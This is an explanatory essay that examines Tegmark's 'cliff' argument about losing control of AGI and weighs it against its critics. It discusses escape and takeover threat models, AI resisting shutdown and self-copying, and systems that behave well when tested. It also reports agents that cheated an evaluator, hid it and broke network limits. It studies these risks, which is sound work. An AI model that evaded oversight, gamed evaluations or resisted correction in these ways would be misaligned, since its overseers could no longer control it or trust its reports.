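# Loss of Control over AGI as the Central Catastrophic Risk: Tegmark's Cliff Argument and Its Critics

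## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, including building better AI. Several large companies are trying to build it, and some researchers fear that people could not control it. The physicist Max Tegmark expressed this fear in November 2024 at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, where he told Euronews Next that "losing control of AGI is just like walking right off a cliff" and then "it's game over for humanity".

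Much of the interview was about American politics. Donald Trump had just won the presidency, and Tegmark thought the prospects for AI safety rules depended heavily on whether Trump listened to Elon Musk, who had supported a proposed AI bill in California. *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* reports that Tegmark's "biggest fear is not generative AI, such as ChatGPT", but AGI that "we could lose control of". The wording is that of the reporter, Davies, and none of the remarks quoted from Tegmark compares AGI with the harms of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) or suggests how much attention those harms deserve. Tegmark complained that many people "latch onto the AGI brand now for hype" and stretch the term to cover whatever they are selling. In his view, AGI in the full sense would be less like the steam engine or the internet and more like "a new species".

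Tegmark is from Stockholm, earned his doctorate in physics at Berkeley and is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to SCAI's *Max TEGMARK* (2025), a conference biography. He is also president of the Future of Life Institute, which "works to steer transformative technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks", according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. The institute covers AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and its work includes grants, policy research and a safety index of AI companies.

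Tegmark opposes AGI but not AI in general. On stage in Lisbon he argued for "tool AI", his term for AI that people build for set purposes and keep under their control, and called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", as Nextgov reported in *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024).

### What counts as AGI

A year and a half earlier, Tegmark (2023) had defined AGI in a TIME essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, as AI able to learn and carry out "most intellectual tasks" that people can, and he counted the development of AI among those tasks. The essay defines superintelligence as "general intelligence far beyond human level". Much of his worry is about AI development, since a system that can do AI research could help build its own successors. In Lisbon he set the bar higher and said that AGI in its original sense, which he dated to the 1950s, can do all human jobs.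 A system without a robot body could meet the 2023 definition but not this one, since it could do most intellectual tasks but could not work as a plumber.

Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, distrusts the idea of "human level". Aguirre (2025) argued in *Keep the Future Human* that people differ enormously at any given task, and that an AI system can be far above them at one task and well below them at another. He prefers to look for three properties in the same system: autonomy (it acts independently), generality (it adapts to many kinds of task) and intelligence (it is good at them). Plenty of software has only one or two of these. For example, a chess program excels at chess but isn't general, and a chatbot that needs a person to check every step is general but not autonomous.

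Aguirre's "full AGI" has all three, at or above the level of top human experts on roughly every intellectual task. He admits that this is a very high standard, since no single human meets it. He therefore allows for two weaker grades, one at the level of an average person and one at the level of an expert with limited autonomy.

Neither definition comes with a test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, proposes one that uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It draws on a long-established theory of human cognition to divide general intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both scored zero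 for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from experience.

This score is a weaker guide to the cliff than one might hope. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and they warn that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, the test also excludes autonomous agency. That is a serious omission for Tegmark's purposes, because a system could in principle score 100% and do nothing except answer questions. A system that loses points for poor memory might still be skilled enough at hacking to break out of the network meant to contain it. Aguirre's definition fits the fear of losing control better because it includes autonomy, though a system might well become hard to control before reaching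 his top grade.

Whether current systems count as AGI depends on which of these definitions one picks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. The Society looked instead at results on existing tests, including ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions and requires it to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, so a verdict on a model can depend on the software used to run it.

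Under the 2023 wording, "most intellectual tasks", one could now fairly say that AGI is here or very close. By Aguirre's account, systems had reached the average-person grade by early 2025, and possibly the expert grade in mathematics and programming; full AGI still has no public example. GPT-5 is the latest model scored on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Australian specialists disputed OpenAI's claim of an "AGI era". Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it was used mainly in technical papers. The Euronews article's contrast between ChatGPT and AGI is now weaker, because the model that prompted the talk of AGI is itself generative AI from the company that makes ChatGPT.

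### What it means to lose control

The definition with the broadest backing comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as cases where general-purpose AI runs "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The definition in the 2025 edition ended instead with "no clear path to regaining control", wording that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces.

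If people regain control after years of effort and at ruinous expense, that is still a loss of control under the 2026 wording, but it is not "game over". Tegmark's image of a cliff fits only the cases where regaining control is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a plan for emergency response, also relies on the distinction between recoverable and irrecoverable losses of control, and such a plan would have little point if every case were hopeless.

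Other definitions are wider. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up to assess the science of AI. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a condition in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", and doesn't require the condition to last. This definition comes close to covering what happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026, although people did stop the AI agents involved. During cybersecurity training and tests, the agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* treats the episode as a warning of one possible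 route to loss of control. "Incident" is a better word for a brief failure that people contain.

The cliff image suggests that people either have control or lack it. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, earlier writing on AI safety mostly took this view. The paper itself treats loss of control as a matter of degree. One policy practitioner interviewed for it complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum". At the mild end, a chatbot that gets past one of its own guardrails would technically qualify. If loss of control does come in degrees, there may be cases where people can notice that they are losing control and regain it, and the cliff image would be misleading for those cases.

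The word "control" is vague too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that most of the literature never defines what being in control means. It also separates people's loss of control from any gain by AI. Severe enough disruption would count as a loss of control even if no AI took over, for example if malfunctioning agents brought down power grids and communications across a continent and left nobody in charge.

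Bengio and colleagues distinguish *active* loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, from *passive* loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their own control weakens. An agent that copies itself to outside servers and blocks attempts to shut it down would be an active case. A passive case would be a government that lets AI draft its budget, then check it, then negotiate it, until no official remains who could write a different one, even though the AI never resisted anyone. Bengio and colleagues say active loss would require systems with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives them the access to do it.

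Tegmark usually means the active kind. He said on stage in Lisbon that once AI systems "get smarter than we are, they will take control", but immediately added that "they'll make us irrelevant", which could happen either way. Aguirre explicitly covers both kinds, saying that people will grant power to superhuman AI or it will take that power. The cliff metaphor fits a seizure of control much better than a slow surrender of it.

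### Severe harms, irreversible harms and present harms

A harm is irreversible when people can no longer restore their earlier position or choose another course, however large or small the harm is. A badly broken leg is a severe harm that heals. Throwing away the only print of an old family photograph is irreversible, though most people soon get over it. The cliff metaphor can obscure this distinction because a fall from a cliff is usually both terrible and permanent.

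With AI, too, the severity of a harm and its irreversibility are separate questions. A loss of control that people could never reverse need not end in extinction, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*; humanity might survive but remain stuck indefinitely in a marginal or miserable position. A runaway system could also do enormous damage before people shut it down for good, after which they would rebuild. "Game over for humanity" describes a harm that is both as severe and as irreversible as possible, so the claim needs separate arguments for severity and irreversibility.

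A harm can be irreversible for an individual but not for humanity. Present harms are those that deployed AI already causes, such as fraud, deepfakes, discrimination, damage to mental health and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues regard scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, though systematic figures on their frequency and severity remain scarce. Some present harms are irreversible for the victim, as when a person dies because a chatbot gave bad medical advice. Tegmark means that humanity as a whole would lose its options, whereas a society that suffers a great deal of fraud can still pass laws against it.

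Tegmark's own statements about present harms are milder than the Euronews summary might suggest. In TIME he listed more than a dozen side effects of AI short of superintelligence, from bias and privacy loss to cyberattacks and mental health problems, and added, "I support more focus on all of them." He objected to people who want to drop the subject of extinction because it distracts from those problems. His reason was that if superintelligence kills everyone, "all other risks will stop mattering". Taken at full strength, that is a reason to put loss of control first, which is more than his objection requires.

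### Three propositions in one image

Put together, the remark in Lisbon and the essay in TIME amount to three propositions:

- Loss of control over AGI is likely enough to matter.
- People could not undo it.
- It should therefore come before present harms.

In the cliff sentence, Tegmark claims only that people could not undo a loss of control over AGI. The sentence does not address how close they are to losing it. His reasons for thinking that the loss is both likely and permanent involve AI that improves itself and becomes far more capable than people, but they are not part of the cliff image.

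One can accept any of the three claims and reject another. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think AI will never have the capabilities that loss of control requires, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Such a person can agree that loss of control would be irreversible but deny that it is likely. Someone else may expect AI systems to escape control within a few years, but also expect engineers to regain it after heavy losses. A third person may accept Tegmark's claims that loss of control is likely and irreversible and still put present harms first, perhaps because their victims already exist, or because nobody knows what work today would make loss of control less likely. Someone could also put loss of control first while thinking it reversible, if the damage done before control was regained would be bad enough.

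The propositions depend on one another slightly, because what counts as "likely enough" depends on what is at stake. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a power cut tonight would worry few people, but the same chance of a crash would ground an airline. Anyone who believes that loss of control would be final will therefore consider a lower probability likely enough. The UN panel takes no position on how likely loss of control is. It does not predict severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

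## Tegmark's case that losing control of AGI could not be undone

Most of Tegmark's reasons are in the TIME essay, which takes its frame from *Don't Look Up*, a film about scientists who cannot get anyone to act on an approaching asteroid. He goes through thirteen excuses for ignoring superintelligence, each worded as an excuse for ignoring the asteroid, and answers them in turn. He never sets the answers out as a single argument, but they amount to one:

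1. Intelligence is information processing, which silicon can do as well as brains can.
2. AGI, which several companies are trying to build, can do AI research.
3. AI that does AI research will soon lead to superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources.
5. Nobody has a reliable way to give it the right goals or to keep it under control.
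6. Competition pushes developers to build it anyway.

If all six are true, people will soon share the planet with something that is far more capable than they are and that they cannot direct. Showing that they could never recover from this takes a further argument.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Tegmark uses the claim about information processing to answer people who think human-level intelligence can exist only in brains. He calls their view "carbon chauvinism" and invites them to predict publicly which tasks AI will never be able to do. Given what systems such as GPT-6 Astra can do, Tegmark's claim is the easiest of the six to grant, but it implies only that AGI is possible and doesn't establish when it will arrive.

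Tegmark's definition of AGI includes AI development, so AGI can do AI research by definition. The question is whether anyone will build a system that fits the definition. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wrote that systems less powerful than AGI were already helping to design improved versions of themselves.

Tegmark bases the step to superintelligence on an argument that the mathematician Irving J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

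Tegmark quotes this passage and adds in brackets that Good's machine is "what we now call AGI". But Good's machine far surpasses the cleverest person at everything, which makes it a superintelligence by Tegmark's own definition. Tegmark's AGI only has to do most of what people can do. A system that merely matched human researchers could still make progress, since human researchers do, but Good's argument gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion from it.

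Tegmark's own reason is that people would no longer be involved in AI research. Progress now moves at the pace of human research and development, with years between doublings. Without people, he thinks, doublings might take weeks or hours, up to a physical limit of about 10<sup>33</sup> times the computing that today's best machines get from the same amount of matter. He also argues that progress need not come from ever larger versions of current models. Einstein's brain outperformed GPT-4 at physics after training on far less data and ran on 12 watts, which means that much better designs must exist, and AGI could search for them.

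*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives further reasons to doubt that AI will stall at the human level. MIRI's researchers, who have worked on the control of superintelligence for two decades, point out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. They add that it is easier to give an AI system more computing power than to widen the human birth canal, whose size they think held back the evolution of larger brains. They also cite the game of Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where MIRI posted the essay, objected that Go was cherry-picked and that AI had taken much longer to cross the human range in chess, mathematics and programming. A defender of the essay conceded that its wording was "decidedly hyperbolic"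 and suggested "within just a handful of years" instead.

An explosion also requires each advance to speed up research more than the remaining problems slow it down, and nobody knows whether that would happen. But Tegmark's argument may not need an explosion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical model of AI that improves AI, includes an example in which developers prevent an explosion by moving a growing share of research effort from capability to oversight. Capability then grows only exponentially, but oversight still falls behind because the example assumes that extra effort yields less in oversight research than in capability research, and that oversight problems get harder faster. Oversight therefore grows roughly as the square root of capability, so a hundredfold gain in capability comes with about a tenfold gain in oversight. Different assumptions could reverse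 the result, which is why the paper recommends measuring how quickly oversight research responds to effort as well as how much money it gets.

### Instrumental goals

Instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, are useful for reaching many other goals. Tegmark thinks that a superintelligence with "almost any open-ended goal" would have both of these instrumental goals.

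*The Problem* illustrates the mechanism with a system whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who stands in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. The ball stays at the bottom if someone switches the system off or gives it a different goal, so the system has a reason to resist both, even without any instinct for survival. Aguirre sees the same pattern in corporations, which may pursue only profit and still end up seeking political power, keeping secrets and undermining research that shows their products are harmful.

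Much depends on the word "open-ended". A system told to book one train ticket and then stop has little to gain from controlling a power station. MIRI replies that customers want AI that can carry a long project through repeated surprises, and that a system can't do this without persistently steering towards an outcome. This is a sensible prediction about what companies will build, but it is a weaker claim than a law about intelligence itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is suitably careful here, calling its premises "plausible but not certain". They are that there will be strong incentives to build powerful agents, that imperfectly controlled agents are probably easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and that some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over people.

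Experiments so far give them modest support. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that would help a system escape control. They rated the evidence for self-preservation and for strategic deception as "weakly plausible", meaning that the findings were positive but had serious limitations. None of the studies was rigorous enough to establish that a system had any of the properties, mostly because the test settings were artificial. Three of the six reviewers hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, so hostility is unlikely to explain their caution. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and the reviewers stress that their ratings measure the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger.

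The Effective Altruism Forum essay *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a power-seeking, misaligned AGI would more likely cooperate with humans or avoid them than subjugate them. The argument concerns parties that are each powerful enough to hurt the other, so it fits AI at roughly the human level much better than superintelligence. MIRI gives horses as a counterexample. People traded food and shelter for horses' work until cars did the work better, and then sent the surplus horses to the glue factory.

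### Control and competition

In 2023 Tegmark wrote that researchers had "failed to develop a trustworthy plan" for making superintelligence share human goals or keeping it under control. *The Problem* explains why the usual methods fall short. Developers use a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, rather than writing the system line by line, and good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals. Evolution, for instance, selected humans for spreading their genes, but they ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which served that purpose until junk food was invented. Much of today's training also depends on people rating the system's answers, which fails once the answers are too advanced for the raters to judge.

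One remedy would be to read the system's goals directly, which is a hope of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *The Problem* grants that the field has made some progress, but reports that its pioneers are clear that they are still "fundamentally in the dark" about what happens inside these systems. This is good support for Tegmark's claim because the pioneers have every reason to want their own tools to work. MIRI also warns that if developers reject every candidate system whose thoughts look dangerous, they may only make such thoughts harder to detect.

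Another plan is for each generation of AI to help control the next. Aguirre compares this to a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors, who will do what the fern wants only as far as chief executives care about ferns. Engels, Tegmark and colleagues (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025) tested weaker AI systems as overseers of stronger ones in simple games and found that oversight generally succeeds less often as the gap in ability grows.

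Tegmark's evidence on competition is that by 2023 the industry had done four things cautious researchers had advised against: teaching powerful AI to write code, connecting it to the internet, letting outside programmers build on it, and starting an arms race. He credits company leaders with good intentions but says that "no player can pause alone". Aguirre describes the ways such a race could end. Someone might stop it by agreement or force. One party might win and stop the others, though nuclear-armed rivals would foresee this and have strong reason to attack first. The racers might destroy each other's capacity to continue. Or several of them might reach superintelligence at about the same time, all moving as fast as they can.

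Competition is political, however, and politics can change. Aguirre himself recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their arsenals once both understood that even an unanswered nuclear attack would ruin the attacker. Tegmark must also believe that the race can stop, since he writes essays asking people to stop it.

The claim about control is the most important of the six. If developers could reliably control a superintelligence, the other five claims could all be true and people would still be in charge, though perhaps the wrong people. Denying the intelligence explosion does little to weaken the argument, because slow progress can still lead to a system that nobody can control, though it gives researchers more time to find a method of control. MIRI and Aguirre both allow that such a method may exist in principle, so the claim depends on whether research on control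 succeeds before research on building superintelligence does, and it could become false.

### Why people could not recover

Tegmark says little in TIME about why the loss of control would last. The fullest reasons come from writers who share his conclusion. The first is that the systems' instrumental goals would lead them to resist correction. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats this as a key difference from an ordinary malfunction. The damage from a malfunction may spread, but power-seeking agents would also work to defeat the clean-up. People would use whatever power they had left to disable or repair such systems, which, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), would give the systems an incentive to take that power away.

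AGI systems could also copy themselves. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) compares escaped AGI to invasive species such as the cane toad, which are extremely hard to eradicate once they have spread. An AGI could open a cryptocurrency wallet, earn money and rent servers for more copies, and nobody can recall a model once copies of it are in circulation. Built-in safeguards would not last either. Removing them from Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees. The evidence that AI systems can spread by themselves is mixed. Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of autonomous replication, which reached opposite conclusions, and rated it "speculative". Since then, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, researchers have built a laboratory prototype of a computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines and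 runs those models on the machines it has captured. He describes it as self-sustaining. However, it runs on openly available models, and a system that needs a large data centre would have far fewer places to hide.

A superintelligence would presumably also plan better than the people trying to stop it. *The Problem* compares it to the chess program Stockfish. People can predict that Stockfish will win even though they can't predict its moves in detail, and it takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates the opponent. A capable system would behave well until it was in a position to succeed, so people might not discover that they had lost control until they could no longer regain it.

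By then people might also depend on the AI. Aguirre expects them to hand over one decision after another because its advice is good, until the systems in charge "can no more be turned off than oil companies". If AI runs the hospitals, the payment system and the food supply, switching it off could kill a great many people, and that danger would protect it even if it made no threats.

Finally, no outside party could step in. When a company collapses, courts and creditors take over, and when a government loses control of its territory, other governments can send help. But Aguirre points out that if humanity loses control to AI, so do the American government, the Chinese Communist Party and every other authority that might have organised a rescue.

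None of these reasons alone would make a loss permanent. People can unplug a system that resists correction if it is all in one building. Dependence alone would make recovery slow and extremely expensive, but countries have rebuilt from worse. The case for permanence needs several of these reasons to hold at once, for a system clearly better at strategy than its opponents. It also assumes that people would have no strong AI on their side. Some readers of *The Problem* reject that assumption because they expect huge numbers of different AI systems to compete and hold one another in check, as firms do in a market. Others reply that copies of the same few models might share the same goals, and that people could lose everything in a market among machines even if no law were broken.

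### Two fuller versions

Aguirre, who is now executive director of the Future of Life Institute, developed the argument about control much further in his essay *Control Inversion* (2025). Clark (2025) commented in *Import AI 435* that November, when the essay was new, that it "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety". The essay starts with what human control would require. People would have to understand the system and be able to change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

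The essay then gives three arguments that people could not do this with a superintelligence. Control is adversarial, and people would face an opponent faster and more strategic than they are. Even if its goals were perfectly good, its thinking would be too fast and complicated for anyone to direct it. The people who might build proper controls are also in a commercial race that rewards them for handing more decisions to AI.

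The argument about speed goes well beyond Tegmark, who in TIME still hopes for an "aligned" superintelligence. Aguirre illustrates it with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate, so the staff get through almost a year in one of the executive's weeks. Even if the staff were entirely loyal, the executive could not run the company, because every order would arrive months after the situation it was meant for. On this view, an aligned superintelligence might treat people well, but it would be a benevolent ruler and not a tool. Aguirre concludes that whoever builds it first will not possess its power for long, if at all.

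He has also said that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", which seems too strong. Ashby's law, the formal result he cites, is roughly that a controller needs as many knobs as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. This is a serious obstacle to steering a superintelligence in detail, but shutting one down takes only one working knob. For shutdown, then, the argument depends mostly on the claim that the system would disable the switch. Aguirre admits in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics, and he allows that control might be possible for systems that developers verify mathematically and expand very gradually.

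MIRI goes further than Tegmark and expects human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like current methods. Its research leadership puts the probability at 90% or more unless governments act aggressively and soon. Tegmark's essay asks for a six-month pause and describes huge benefits if things go well, while MIRI wants a worldwide halt until there is scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence and survive.

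The most distinctive argument in *The Problem* is that developers of superintelligence may not be able to learn from their mistakes. Engineers normally get a technology to work by watching it fail and fixing it. Some failures of superintelligence might appear only when the system is strong enough to take over, and then nobody would be left to fix them. MIRI describes the challenge as solving the problem "on the first critical try". Tests on weaker systems are of limited help, just as giving people power in a board game, while they know they are being watched, shows little about whether they would abuse real power.

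In the LessWrong discussion of this point, one of the essay's defenders compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. The defender argued that however much its keepers learn from the baby dragon, they have to apply the lessons correctly the first time it is able to burn the city down, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. A critic agreed that the situations before and after that point differ but denied that this makes failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic thought the risk depends on whether anything relevant changes between the test and the real thing, and accepted that it might if the AI were already working against its keepers and waiting for its chance. This worry is narrower than the one about having to succeed on the first try, and it is a better one because researchers can look for signs of it in systems that are still too weak to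 do much harm.

### Would AGI be enough?

In Lisbon, Tegmark spoke of losing control of AGI, but nearly everything above concerns superintelligence. The difference matters because Aguirre concedes that AI at the level of a human expert could be manageable even if it acted independently. Society already more or less manages many clever people with their own plans.

Human-level systems might still be dangerous because of their numbers and speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes the kind of model he expects, which its developer runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

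Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs a million copies of a human-level system at ten times human speed. In a year, they would do ten million person-years of work, as if everyone in Sweden were an expert working for the company. If the copies also worked nights and weekends, the figure would be about four times higher.

Ten million person-years of thinking do not produce ten million person-years of results. Amodei notes that the physical world may hold such systems back, and MIRI similarly points out that a car a hundred times faster won't let anybody shop for groceries a hundred times faster. Some problems also have to be solved in order, so extra workers just wait. The million copies also depend on chips that somebody owns and on power for the buildings that house them. A nation of ten million experts would be a formidable opponent, but it could be beaten, as countries of that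 size have been in past wars.

The AI Frontiers commentary makes the strongest case that AGI alone would be enough to make a loss of control permanent. It predicts that released AGI would become part of government and business until no human institution could quickly change course. But its account of humans losing their place for good also relies on AGI that keeps upgrading its own intelligence. The human-level version of the argument can therefore explain how people lose control of AGI, and how that might become very hard to reverse, but its claim of permanence depends on superintelligence.

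The Lisbon remark therefore makes most sense if AGI is the edge of the cliff and superintelligence is the fall. *Control Inversion* takes this view and argues that superintelligence would follow AGI much faster than most people assume. Tegmark can fairly discuss the two together if the gap is a few months, but a gap of several years would give people time to study human-level systems, and to use them, before facing anything stronger. One critic of *The Problem* guessed that a three-year gap would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

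### Cliff, asteroid and rhino

Tegmark had used the cliff image before Lisbon, in the last paragraph of the TIME essay, where he says that humanity is "racing toward a cliff" but still has time to change course. The image adds a point missing from the six claims, that AI development remains beneficial right up to the loss of control. Each improvement brings real benefits, and the last safe system would be the most useful one so far, so people could not tell from experience when to stop. Tegmark calls the competition between countries a "suicide race" because it has no winner, since whoever is in front goes over the cliff first.

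But the cliff image implies a single edge that humanity crosses once. People can usually see a cliff, but *The Problem* argues against waiting to see what happens partly because the point of no return is hard to predict. There may also be several edges, with different companies approaching each at different times.

The asteroid is the better image for a shared danger that experts can see coming. Tegmark cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction, and he uses the asteroid to ask why this threat gets so little response. The analogy is imperfect because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit and broadly agree on the result, and because asteroids, unlike AI, are not built by people. The film partly makes up for the second difference, since its characters delay because the asteroid is full of valuable minerals. Tegmark says people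 oppose a pause for the same kind of reason, because superintelligence could bring great value.

Tegmark's comparison with the West African black rhino supplies a mechanism for extinction. People exterminated the rhino because they were smarter and had other plans for its habitat and horns, not because they hated it. A superintelligence might likewise wipe out humanity as a side effect that humans could no more foresee than the rhinos could, perhaps by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from rusting. This is the most informative of his three images, but it fits the idea of a cliff least well, because the rhinos declined over decades, with no single moment at which they lost. The rhinos also never had any say in what humans wanted, whereas people are choosing how to train AI, however clumsily. Some humans tried to save the rhino, which suggests that a more intelligent species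 can come to care about a weaker one, though in this case too late.

### The Compton constant

In 2025 Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate the probability that a superintelligence would escape human control. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. Some of Compton's colleagues feared that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. As the story goes, Compton worked out that the odds were tiny and so supported the Trinity test of July 1945. Tegmark wants AI companies to do the same before they go ahead. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

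The precedent is less certain than it sounds. Engels and colleagues, who use the term in their oversight study, call the story apocryphal and give Compton's estimate as less than 3 in 100,000. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it escaping human control* (2025) reports that Compton told an interviewer in 1959 that the odds were slightly less than one in three million, about ninety times lower. Jason Matheny gave another version while director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. He said that Enrico Fermi may have put the chance as high as 10%, and that physicists showed why the catastrophe was impossible only after the test. Like Tegmark, Matheny concluded that people should do better next time, but his account makes Trinity an example of what to avoid.

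The calculation would also be much harder for AI. Whether the air can burn depends on nuclear reactions that physicists can measure, but no comparable theory covers superintelligence. Engels and colleagues suggest estimating the risk from how often overseers fail in realistic tests, but they acknowledge that their own games are simple and that they produced deceptive behaviour by instructing models to deceive. Unlike nitrogen, an AI system could also behave differently when tested, and one that was trying to escape would have a good reason to let the overseers win. Informed guesses range from negligible to Tegmark's own 90%, so two companies could follow his advice and publish very different numbers. Tegmark says companies should agree on one method, partly because an agreed result would put political pressure on all of them.

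Even a small constant could be alarming if companies take the risk repeatedly. Suppose that each new superintelligent system has the same probability *p* of escaping, independently of the others, and that a new one arrives at regular intervals of length *τ*. The probability that people are still in control after a time *t* is then

*P*(*t*) = (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*/*τ*</sup>.

With *p* at 10%, the chance of still being in control falls below one half after seven systems. With *p* at 1%, it takes 69 systems. If a new system arrives every six months, that point comes after three and a half years in the first case and about 35 years in the second. Engels and colleagues point out that policy could help by making the attempts less frequent as well as safer.

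In this picture, the danger is spread over many steps, each with some chance of going over a cliff that no one can see clearly. The formula also treats every failure as permanent. If people could recover from some failures, it would overstate the danger, and even a company that had calculated its Compton constant perfectly would not know by how much.

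## The argument that an irreversible loss outranks present harms

Even if Tegmark is right that people could never undo a loss of control over AGI, that alone does not put it ahead of fraud, deepfakes or any other present harm. People do irreversible things all the time, often sensibly. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) helped to bring irreversible choices into cost-benefit analysis. They warned that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken" (quoted in Fisher and Hanemann, 1985, *Quasi-Option Value*). Irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, but one still has to weigh those benefits against the costs.

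Putting an irreversible loss ahead of present harms requires several further premises. The loss must be large as well as permanent, and its probability must not be negligible. Effort must be able to lower that probability enough to do more good than the same effort would do against present harms. The work must also be urgent, since people could otherwise deal with present harms now and with AGI later. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) mainly disputes the urgency. The commentary grants that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous, but puts other harms first because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician. Agents have improved so much since then that this reason largely no longer applies.

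### How much people would lose

The usual way to compare harms is by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of a thousand deaths therefore counts the same as ten certain deaths. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) applied this method to existential risks, which threaten humanity with early extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A loss of control that left everyone alive but permanently powerless could count as one.

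Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, while the second would also end all future history.

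Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for about 10<sup>16</sup> more lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) would then be worth a hundred million lives.

This assumes that a life usually has positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet. Many people reject the last assumption because failing to create someone does not seem like killing them. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same reduction in risk is worth 80 lives. That is still a good reason to reduce the risk if doing so is cheap, but it is more than a million times weaker than if future people also count.

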